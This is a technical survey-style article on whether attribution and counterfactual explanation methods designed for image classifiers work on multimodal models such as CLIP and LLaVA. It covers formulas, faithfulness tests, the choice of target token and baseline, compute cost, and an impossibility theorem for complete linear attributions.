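# Do Explanation Methods Built for Image Classifiers Work on Multimodal Foundation Models?

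## How the methods explain an image classifier, and what would count as transfer

An image classifier takes one picture and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. Much of the research on explaining classifiers used convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through layers of learned filters. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained one on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training produces a huge number of numerical parameters but no readable rules, so nobody can tell by inspecting the parameters why the network put a given photograph in one class and not another.

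Explanation methods address that question one prediction at a time. Attribution methods score each part of the input for its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, usually viewed as colour over the photograph. Counterfactual methods return a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different output. Heatmaps matured largely on image classifiers. Counterfactual methods developed mainly on tabular data, such as credit records, and researchers have since adapted them to image classifiers. Many models now in use are multimodal foundation models, which are large pretrained models that accept more than one modality (a type of input, such as image, text, audio or video), serve many tasks and often answer in free text. Whether the older methods still explain these models correctly depends on what each method computes and what it needs from the model.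 Both are easiest to see with one classifier and one photograph.

### Six ways to score a photograph

One of Zeiler and Fergus's test photographs shows a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. Let $x$ be the photograph, and let the target score $f_c(x)$ be the number that the network assigns to class $c$, here "Pomeranian". An attribution method explains one target score, not the whole network. For a classifier, the target score is easy to choose because we can use the score of the highest-scoring class.

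Occlusion is the most direct method. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the output at each position. The score of a region $R$ is then

$$a_R = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{-R}),$$

where $x_{-R}$ is the photograph with $R$ covered. A region counts for as much as the target score falls when the square hides it. Over the dog's face, the square sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". When it hid the face and left the ball in view, the top class changed to "tennis ball".

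Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the single square with thousands of random masks. Each mask $M_i$ dims part of the picture, the network scores what remains, and the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel ranks high if the target score tends to be high whenever that pixel stays visible. Petsiuk and colleagues drew their masks on a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and then enlarged them smoothly, because masks that switch single pixels on and off are too numerous to sample well and can make the score jump erratically. They needed 4,000 masks per picture for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard classifiers, so RISE is slow. In return, RISE and occlusion require nothing from inside the model. Any model will do that takes a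 picture and returns a number.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, went inside the network. Its last convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern and still preserve where in the picture the pattern lies. The gradient $\partial f_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the target score changes with the value in one cell of one map. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map and uses the averages as weights:

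$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. In words: add up the feature maps, each weighted by how strongly the target score depends on it, and keep the positive part. For VGG-16 the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph. One forward pass and part of a backward pass suffice.

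Gradients have a weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that reads off the gradient gives $x$ no credit for an output that $x$ alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a neutral input that stands for the absence of any feature (for photographs, usually a black image), and collects the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

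$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Each pixel's score is its distance from the baseline times the average gradient along the path from the baseline. In the toy example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so $x$ receives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

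Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also shares out a total, but it works backwards through the network's connections. If each neuron $k$ in one layer holds relevance $R_k$, the simplest rule gives neuron $j$ in the layer below

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. Relevance starts as the target score at the top and flows down in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed, until it reaches the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different scores this way, because the rule depends on the wiring.

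Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are $d$ pixels or, more practically, regions, which together form the set $N$. Let $v(S)$ be the target score when only the regions in $S$ are present and the rest take their baseline values. The score of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

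A region's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding that region raises the target score, taken over every order in which the regions could be added. Computing it exactly for pixels is infeasible. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000! orderings and that each requires 10,000 runs of the network, whereas Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 runs. Many of the partial images also look unlike anything in the training data.

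Two sound methods can give different scores to the same input, even before they are applied to a new kind of model. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values assign one half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues, who advocate Integrated Gradients, acknowledge that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. The output here comes entirely from the interaction between the variables, since neither alone raises it above zero, and the same difficulty arises when the two inputs are an image and a sentence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that every attribution method builds in choices about what absence means and what to compare against, and that its scores have meaning only relative to those choices.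 They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The smallest change that flips the class

A heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier relied on, but not which feature of that part mattered. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto of open problems in the field, gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the reason for the class "young adult". The viewer cannot tell whether the whiteness of the teeth or the smile mattered. A counterfactual explanation could show which did by changing one and leaving the other alone.

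Finding such an explanation is an optimisation problem. For a photograph $x$ in class $c$ and a different class $c'$, the counterfactual is

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}\,\in\,\mathcal{R}} \; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f_k(\tilde{x}) = c',$$

where $d$ measures how far the new picture is from the old one and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of realistic pictures. In plain words, it is the smallest realistic change that flips the class. For the Pomeranian and the class "Chihuahua", the answer might be the same dog in the same pose with a short, smooth coat.

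The realism condition matters most because, without it, the smallest change that flips the class usually produces an adversarial example, a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice that still fools the network. Selvaraju and colleagues made one from a photograph of a cat and a dog, which VGG-16 then classed as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. A viewer learns nothing from it about cats, dogs or airliners. The grey square that turned "Pomeranian" into "tennis ball" also fails the definition, because no real scene contains the square and nobody searched for the smallest one. Realism has no simple formula, so in practice a second model is needed to generate believable pictures, and the explanation then depends on that model as well.

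Selvaraju and colleagues use "counterfactual explanation" differently, for a Grad-CAM heatmap with the sign of its gradients reversed. This heatmap marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. It contains no changed picture, so it counts as an attribution here.

### Testing a heatmap

Nobody has a definitive record of which pixels a trained network used, so one approach is to compare the heatmap with a region that people have marked. Suppose annotators outline the Pomeranian, which fills 90 cells of a grid, and 60 cells of the heatmap exceed a brightness threshold, 45 of them on the dog. Precision, the share of the bright area that lies on the object, is 45/60, or 0.75. Recall, the share of the object that is bright, is 45/90, or 0.5. Intersection over union divides the overlap by the total area that either region covers, giving 45/(60 + 90 − 45), or about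 0.43. Any of the three can serve as a localisation score, and all of them depend on the threshold, which Selvaraju and colleagues set at 15% of the maximum brightness. A cruder variant, the pointing game, checks only whether the brightest point falls on the object. In Petsiuk and colleagues' tests on VGG16, RISE's brightest point fell on the object 87% of the time for photographs from PASCAL VOC and 51% of the time for those from MSCOCO.

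A localisation score measures how well a heatmap agrees with people's judgement of where the object is, but the network may have relied on something else. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car by the road it is on. A correct heatmap would then highlight the road and score badly. Researchers call this reliance on incidental cues the "Clever Hans" effect. Longo and colleagues cite a classifier that identified horses by a copyright watermark common in horse pictures.

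Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that leave people out. For the deletion test, remove pixels in order of importance, most important first, and track the target score. If $x^{(q)}$ is the photograph with the top fraction $q$ of its pixels set to a constant value, the deletion score is the area under the curve,

$$D = \int_0^1 f_c\big(x^{(q)}\big)\, dq,$$

and lower is better, because removing what the network relied on should make the score collapse early. The insertion test runs the other way. It starts from a heavily blurred copy, restores pixels in the same order and rewards a large area. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

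An old objection to these tests is that a network may lose confidence in an altered photograph only because it never saw one like it in training, as Sundararajan and colleagues remark of earlier pixel-perturbation tests. Restoring pixels can also create misleading evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network may classify an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharp heatmaps and insertion favours spread-out ones, and recommends deletion because it starts with images close to a real photograph. The choice of test can reverse a ranking, so one score alone is weak evidence that a method works. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which averaged over 100 samples per dataset, RISE beat a version of LRP on ImageNet insertion by 0.50 to 0.28 but lost to it on deletion, where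 lower is better, by 0.044 to 0.014.

Parameter randomisation checks something more basic, whether the heatmap depends on what the network has learned. The test replaces the network's trained parameters with random ones, computes the heatmap again, and measures how similar the two heatmaps are, for instance by rank correlation. The randomised network has not been trained to recognise dogs, so if its heatmap still outlines the Pomeranian, the method was tracing edges in the photograph and the trained network had little effect on the result. Failing this check is strong evidence against a method. Passing shows only that the method's output depends on the parameters, not that its scores are right.

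### Two kinds of multimodal model

In *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2025) define a foundation model in the usual way, as one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks. They add that researchers still disagree about where the category begins. Two kinds of foundation model matter for images and text, and they differ most in their outputs.

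An image-text encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks side by side. One turns a picture into a vector $E_I(x)$, the other turns a text $t$ into a vector $E_T(t)$ of the same length, and the output is a similarity score, typically the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x, t) = \frac{E_I(x) \cdot E_T(t)}{\lVert E_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(t)\rVert}.$$

Given the photograph of the Pomeranian and the question "Which breed is this dog?", the encoder outputs only a score for how well the question matches the picture, which doesn't answer the question. The user has to rewrite the question as candidate captions, such as "a photo of a Pomeranian" and "a photo of a Chihuahua", and pick the one with the highest score. This makes the encoder a classifier whose classes are listed by the user. The similarity score is a single number, so it can replace $f_c(x)$ in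 every formula above, but it depends on the wording of the caption as well as on the picture.

A generative vision-language model accepts the question as it stands. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, describe the common design, to which the open model LLaVA belongs. A vision encoder, often the image half of CLIP, turns the photograph into a series of vectors. A bridge module, sometimes just a few small network layers, translates these into the form that a large language model takes as input. The language model then receives the translated picture together with the question, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The system picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the step until the answer is complete: "It is a Pomeranian."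 The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a question $q$ is

$$P(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The classifier produced one score for "Pomeranian", whereas a multimodal model generating text produces a new set of probabilities at each step, conditional on the words already written, and it isn't obvious which probability to explain.

### What transfer can mean

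The inventors of the classic methods expected few problems with transfer. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the target score could be any differentiable quantity, including the words of a caption, and they applied Grad-CAM to captioning and to visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow". But question-answering systems of that period typically chose from about 1,000 stock answers, so the task was still classification. Two years later Petsiuk and colleagues put the probability of the next word into the RISE formula and showed heatmaps for "horse" and "carriage" in a caption, but they gave only this one illustration and did not test the result.

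Doubts about transfer arose with large generative models. In their manifesto of 27 open problems, Longo and colleagues wrote that explanation methods had so far been mostly limited to classification and regression (the prediction of a number) and that generative models needed "completely new approaches". Their main reason is scale: these models have billions of parameters, and neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Sun, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, state that methods for a single modality no longer meet users' needs. Lin and colleagues are more optimistic and find that interpretability methods carry over to multimodal models with moderate adjustments, but they mean methods for inspecting the inside of language models, a different family from the six above. Of the 122 studies up to January 2025 that Kazmierczak and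 colleagues collected, only 26 deal with explaining foundation models themselves. The rest use foundation models as tools, 76 for models with explanations built into their design and 20 for explanations computed after training.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "transfer", which covers four separate claims.

The weakest claim is that the method can be run on the new model and produce scores. Occlusion meets this condition wherever there is a number to measure again after hiding part of the input. LRP needs more work because, as Longo and colleagues note, its rules differ by layer type, and a new architecture may need new ones.

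A stronger claim is that the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used, whether or not they look reasonable. Deletion, insertion and randomisation help test this, as do experiments in which the researcher knows the right answer beforehand. The classic methods did not set an especially high standard on classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their reference for faithfulness, and Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with it over 2,510 photographs. That was higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method, but it leaves most of the ordering unexplained.

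Transfer also depends on whether an explanation covers all of the model's input. An image classifier has one input, so a heatmap over the image covers everything. A generative vision-language model uses the image, the question and the part of the answer already written, and sometimes audio or video. An explanation that scores only the pixels may score them correctly and still omit the word in the question that decided the answer.

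The last claim is that the explanation helps a person spot a fault, predict the model's behaviour, or judge how far to rely on it. There is some evidence for this on classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers heatmaps for photographs that each contained two objects, and asked which object each heatmap depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation. In another experiment, the researchers used Grad-CAM to find that a network for telling doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Such evidence is scarcer for counterfactuals. Longo and colleagues cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 studies with counterfactual methods included any evaluation by people.

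A method can satisfy one of these claims and fail the others, as the 2016 experiment on question answering shows. Grad-CAM ran on the model without trouble, but its heatmaps scored only the photograph and not the words of the question. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the heatmaps with maps of where people had looked, over 1,374 question-picture pairs, and found a rank correlation of 0.136. That is better than chance, but it measures agreement with people. They ran their occlusion comparison and viewer studies only on classifiers.

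## Formal analysis: what the methods assume and generated text does not supply

Every attribution method needs one number to explain. A classifier has its class score, whereas a generative vision-language model computes a new set of token probabilities at each step. Most of the methods also need a neutral input for comparison, and several need either gradients or thousands of runs of the model. Generated text meets some of these conditions easily, but others require a choice that users of classifiers rarely faced.

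### Which number to explain

With an image-text encoder, the similarity score can serve as the target. *SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision-language models on frames from keyhole surgery videos. For encoders with convolutional layers, it compared each frame with candidate prompts such as "The grasper is in the image" and used the similarity of the best-matching prompt as the target score in an otherwise unchanged Grad-CAM formula.

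Many versions of CLIP use a transformer instead, which cuts the picture into patches and has no convolutional feature maps. It does have attention matrices, tables of how much each patch draws on every other patch at a given layer. Cheng and colleagues multiplied each attention matrix $T$ by the gradient of the similarity $s$ with respect to it, entry by entry, and kept the positive part,

$$\tilde{T} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial T} \odot T\Big).$$

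They then accumulated these matrices across the layers to give each patch one score. Like Grad-CAM, this method weights internal signals by their gradients, but it uses a different formula, so evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful on a convolutional classifier doesn't automatically extend to this method.

Text answers leave more room for choice. Suppose a model answers the question about the dog's breed with "It is a Pomeranian."

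One option is to explain the probability of the first answer token. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. There the first token is the whole decision, so the model behaves like a two-class classifier and the old formulas keep their meaning. In the Pomeranian answer, the first token is "It". A first token can still be informative. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token often becomes notably less probable without the image, because it tends to settle the structure of the sentence. But a heatmap for "It" can't show why the model named one breed and not another.

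A user could pick the token that matters, here "Pomeranian", but a token may not be a whole word. In SurgXBench, surgical terms were split into tokens such as "gr" from "grasper" and "yst" from "cystic", so a heatmap for one token may explain only part of the word. The user can also pick a token that the model didn't write. When a model wrongly answers "Yes", *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) computes the attribution for "No" to find the regions that would support the right answer.

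Using the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, avoids having to pick one token. But tokens such as "is" and "a" would be likely with any picture, so they add little except noise, and a long answer has many of them. The score also measures only one exact wording. If hiding a region shifts probability from that wording to "That's a Pomeranian", the score falls although the meaning hasn't changed.

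Xing and colleagues compute each token's log-probability with and without the image, keep the tokens for which the difference exceeds a threshold, and add up only those tokens' log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues let the user select any set of tokens and add up their probabilities rather than their log-probabilities. They argue that gradient methods give distorted heatmaps when the selected tokens depend mostly on the text, and that their own search method doesn't have this problem.

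None of these choices disturbs the mathematics of Integrated Gradients. Let $F$ be any target score that is differentiable along the path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and write $g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$. By the chain rule, the scores add up to

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x').$$

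The derivation does not require $F$ to be a class score. $F$ can also be a similarity or the log-probability of an answer, as long as the answer stays fixed, because picking a token is a discrete step and has no gradient. The method can score the words of a question too, since they enter the network as vectors, though most points on the path between two vectors correspond to no word. Integrated Gradients is linear in $F$, so a pixel's score for the whole answer's log-probability is the sum of its scores for each token's log-probability.

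So additivity transfers completely. But it does not help choose a target score, because the attribution scores add up correctly even for a badly chosen target.

### Grad-CAM for a single token

For LLaVA, the one generative model in their comparison, Cheng and colleagues rewrote Grad-CAM around one token. The target score is the token's logit $z_j$, the raw number that the model computes for it before converting all such numbers into probabilities. In place of a convolutional layer they used the last layer of the language model, where each position of the translated picture has a vector. If $A^k_i$ is the $k$-th entry of the vector at image position $i$, and there are $Z$ image positions, the formula becomes

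$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial A^k_i}, \qquad L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_i\Big).$$

The algebra is the same as before, but the quantities mean something different. In a convolutional classifier, a cell of the feature map responds mainly to the corresponding part of the picture. In a language model, the vectors have passed through many layers that mix information between positions, so the vector at one image position may carry information about other parts of the picture, and the heatmap assigns all of it to that one position.

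The choice of layer also matters. A language model computes the next token's logit from the vector at the last position of the text. The final layer's outputs at the image positions do not affect that logit, so the logit's gradient with respect to them is exactly zero. To produce a heatmap, the recipe must use the vectors at the image positions before the final layer processes them. The last convolutional layer was a natural choice in a classifier because everything after it depended on the whole grid, but a language model has no equally natural choice.

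Grad-CAM applied to a single logit can also highlight a region that changes no probability, a problem classifiers share. This happens when the region raises the logits of all tokens by the same amount. Explaining the difference between two logits, such as "Pomeranian" minus "Chihuahua", removes the problem but requires choosing which logit to subtract.

Cheng and colleagues consider the gradient of the similarity a straightforward explanation for the encoders, but they are more cautious about LLaVA. They write that Grad-CAM may indicate where LLaVA focuses while it generates text but doesn't fully capture its reasoning, and they call their attention analysis of LLaVA "a soft interpretability measure". They ran no test of the LLaVA heatmaps that could confirm or refute this judgement.

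### The words already written

A fixed classifier's score depends only on the image, but the probability of a generated token also depends on the tokens before it, which changes how a heatmap should be read. In a hypothetical example, a model describes a photograph of a player and writes "tennis racket". The probability of "racket" depends on the word "tennis" as well as on the photograph.

| Token | Log-probability with the image | Without the image | Contribution of the image |
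|---|---|---|---|
| "tennis" | −0.2 | −3.0 | 2.8 |
| "racket" | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The image contributed a lot to "tennis" and very little to "racket", because "racket" is a likely word after "tennis" whatever the picture shows. Suppose that each contribution comes entirely from the region with the racket, which scores 2.8 in the heatmap for "tennis" and 0.2 in the heatmap for "racket". Software usually scales each heatmap to its own maximum before colouring it, so the region gets the value 1 in both. The viewer sees the region equally bright in both heatmaps and concludes that the model relied on the image equally for both words.

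Printing the unscaled total next to each heatmap would fix that mistake. Classifiers can have the same problem, since a heatmap for a class with a probability of 0.001 can look as bright as one for the predicted class, but users usually ask only about the predicted class. In a generated sentence, every word is a predicted output, including words that the image barely affected.

The choice of target score also affects the comparison, even when the model and photograph stay the same. The image raises the probability of "tennis" from 0.05 to 0.82 and that of "racket" from 0.74 to 0.90. In log-probabilities, "racket" accounts for 0.2 of the total increase of 3.0, or 7%. If we add probabilities instead, as Chen and colleagues do, its share is about 18%.

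A harder problem is that the figure of 0.2 holds only once "tennis" is on the page. Without the image the model would probably have written another word, and then "racket" would have been unlikely. Suppose that "racket" has a probability of 0.01 after any word other than "tennis", with or without the image. Averaged over what the model might write first, the probability of "racket" as the second word is then

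$$0.82 \times 0.90 + 0.18 \times 0.01 \approx 0.74 \quad \text{with the image, and} \quad 0.05 \times 0.74 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 0.05 \quad \text{without.}$$

In logarithms, that is a contribution of about 2.8, fourteen times the direct figure. Both numbers are correct. The smaller one measures how much the picture helped the model continue with "racket" once it had written "tennis", while the larger one measures how much the picture contributed to the description including a racket at all. Someone checking whether a caption is based on the photograph probably wants the larger number, but the usual methods compute the smaller one because they hold the earlier tokens fixed.

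A token's heatmap can also contain patterns from earlier words. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes maps for one token that share spatial patterns with the maps of preceding words and even punctuation. Its method is one of several that try to subtract this overlap.

### What counts as absent

Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and deletion tests all compare the input with a version that has something missing. Sarpong and Commey list the usual stand-ins: all zeros, the average input, a random example from the training data, a blurred image, and, for a sentence, a paraphrase. Each can be given to a multimodal model, but the difficulty is in how the model processes them.

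Given a black baseline image, a classifier must still spread its probability over a fixed set of classes, none of which means "nothing there", whereas a generative model can write "The image is completely black." Its probability for "Pomeranian" may then be low because it is describing the blackness, so the difference between the original photograph and the baseline reflects both evidence for the breed and a change in what the model is describing. If the image is left out instead, the model may well reply that no image was attached.

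Baselines for the prompt work less well than a grey square does in a photograph. An empty prompt contains no question, so the comparison is between answering a question about breed and doing a different task. Deleting one word can make the sentence ungrammatical or reverse its meaning. A paraphrase keeps the sentence natural but also preserves its meaning, so the comparison measures the effect of the wording, not the content. If the image and prompt both need baselines and their effects interact, the scores can also depend on whether they are removed together or one at a time.

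Even with a satisfactory filling, a feature can be "absent" in more than one sense, and Sarpong and Commey distinguish three. To hide the Pomeranian's face, we can replace it with a fixed grey patch, with patches from other photographs, averaging the results, or with faces that are plausible given the rest of the picture. A plausible face on a fluffy orange body is a Pomeranian's face, so in the last case the target score hardly changes and the face gets almost no credit, however much the model used it. The second and third senses agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels and words are not. This problem affects classifiers just as much, but multimodal inputs add a further dependence, because a question about a dog's breed makes it likely that the photograph contains a dog.

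Chen and colleagues object to comparing only the full image with no image. As they restore regions one by one, a token's probability may rise and then fall. A token with the same probability at both ends would appear not to depend on the picture, even though some regions raised its probability and others lowered it. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the sum of the scores. They instead track the probability through the whole sequence of restored regions. For one test, though, they select "sensitive" tokens by masking the entire image and looking for a change above 0.2, which is the comparison they criticise.

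### Access and cost

Gradients exist inside every vision-language model of the usual design, but only someone who has the model's parameters can compute them. Methods that merely hide parts of the input need less access and more runs. Suppose that software divides the photograph into 64 regions, as Chen and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both do. The bill for one explanation then looks like this:

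| Method | Runs of the model | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | activations and gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300, each forward and backward | gradients |
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 65 | the target score |
| Greedy region search | about 4,160 | the target score |
| Shapley values, 100 random orderings | about 6,300 | the target score |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | the target score |

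Greedy region search, the method of Chen and colleagues, starts with every region hidden, tries each one, keeps the best and repeats until all 64 are ranked. That takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials. Each trial needs two runs, one to test whether the model gives the answer from the chosen regions alone and one to test whether it loses the answer without them, so the full search needs about 4,160 runs. Gu and colleagues report between 4,090 and 4,250 runs for this search on two generative models, close to this total. They also report a faster variant that needs roughly 1,500 to 2,200.

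The 65 runs of occlusion produce a heatmap for every word of the generated answer, because the answer stays fixed and each forward run returns the probability of every token in it. Grad-CAM needs another backward pass for each word. Greedy search doesn't benefit in the same way as occlusion, because the best region to add depends on which word the user wants to explain.

In practice, search is noticeably slower but still usable. For captions written by a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues measured 258 seconds per explanation for their search, 15 for a relative of Grad-CAM, and 36 for IGOS++, which uses gradients to optimise a mask over the picture. Their search needed 16 gigabytes of memory, against 37 and 48 for the other two. Part of that advantage comes from how the other methods were run, since Gu and colleagues cut the memory IGOS++ needed on a LLaVA model of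 the same size from 94 to 19 gigabytes by careful engineering. They also showed that search can be faster when the user doesn't need a full ranking of regions. Their method samples masks that keep a fixed number of regions, shifts the sampling towards regions that recur in the best masks, and returns one mask after about 22 seconds, the same time as IGOS++ in their tests.

When a model is available only through an interface, users can't compute gradients, and the methods they can use depend on what the interface returns. Chen and colleagues call their search a black-box method, but its formula requires the probability of a given token after a given beginning of the answer, which a text-only interface doesn't supply. If the interface reports the probability of the first token, occlusion and search can still be applied to yes/no questions. If it reports no probabilities, one can still hide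 a region and see whether the answer changes, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 repetitions, a share near one half is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so only large effects would be detectable, and occlusion over 64 regions would take 6,500 calls.

### An impossibility result that covers classifiers too

So far the obstacles have come from generated text. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a different kind of limit, on methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the change from the baseline) and linear (if a model is the sum of simpler ones, its scores are the sums of theirs). Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. The theorem states that such a method can do no better than random guessing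 for inferring how the model behaves.

Two invented models with a single feature show how this can happen. The feature is the brightness of a region, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A outputs 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual value, where its output is still rising. Model B has the same two outputs, but it peaks at 0.8 in between and is falling at the actual value. With only one feature, completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both models. If a user asks whether more brightness would raise the output, the correct answer is "yes" for A and "no" for B. Any rule that answers from the score alone must treat the two models alike. If it says "yes" with probability $p$, it is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1 - p$, so its average accuracy is one half, the same as a coin flip. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the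 scores for a sum of one-feature functions can be computed one function at a time.

The theorem assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its values further away, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the user's question concerns the neighbourhood of the input and that the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. The result is a worst case. It shows that models like A and B exist among those the user can't rule out, but it doesn't show that Integrated Gradients misleads on any particular network. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable demands at once, which is broader than the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, occlusion and RISE because they aren't complete, but that is no evidence in their favour. The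 plain gradient has weaknesses, but it gives the correct answer to the question about brightness if the neighbourhood is small enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the richness condition for neural networks in general, so a small image classifier meets it as readily as LLaVA does. The log-probability of a fixed answer is a function of the input, just as a class score is, so the theorem covers both to the same extent. The theorem is therefore as strong an objection to the original use of Integrated Gradients on image classifiers as it is to using the method on vision-language models.

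Large models do differ in how much computation the remedy takes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state exactly what they want to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out, which can beat more elaborate methods. If that took, say, 2,000 runs per feature, 64 image regions would need 128,000 runs, or a little over two hours for one answer at the speed Chen and colleagues measured for LLaVA. Narrower questions need far fewer runs. Testing whether the model would still say "Pomeranian" without the tennis ball takes one more run, on a believable picture of the same dog with no ball.

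## Heatmaps on image-text encoders: localisation benchmarks and studies with viewers

Heatmap methods should be easier to apply to image-text encoders such as CLIP than to other multimodal models, because the similarity between image and caption can replace the class score and nobody has to choose a token to explain. If heatmaps on CLIP are poor, text generation can't be the cause, because CLIP doesn't generate text.

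### From class score to caption score

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) puts several of the adapted methods in a common notation. For encoders like CLIP, these methods all use the similarity $s$ as the target score but combine different signals from inside the encoder.

Relevance propagation for transformers, a method of Chefer and colleagues, starts from the matrices that Cheng and colleagues used on surgical images: each layer's attention, multiplied by the gradient of the similarity, with negative values set to zero. A layer computes several attention matrices side by side, called heads, and the method averages over them. Writing $\tilde{T}_l$ for the result at layer $l$, it then multiplies through the layers,

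$$R = (I + \tilde{T}_L)\cdots(I + \tilde{T}_2)(I + \tilde{T}_1),$$

and reads off the row for the class token, an extra position whose final vector represents the whole picture. The identity matrix $I$ preserves what each position already held.

In the first layer of a two-layer encoder, the patch with the dog might attend to the patch with the ball with weight 0.5. In the second, the class token might attend to the dog patch with weight 0.3. If all other weights are zero, the dog patch scores 0.3 and the ball patch scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, although the class token never attended to the ball patch directly. Grad-CAM doesn't multiply weights across layers, so it would credit the dog patch with all the information that had reached it, including what came from the ball patch.

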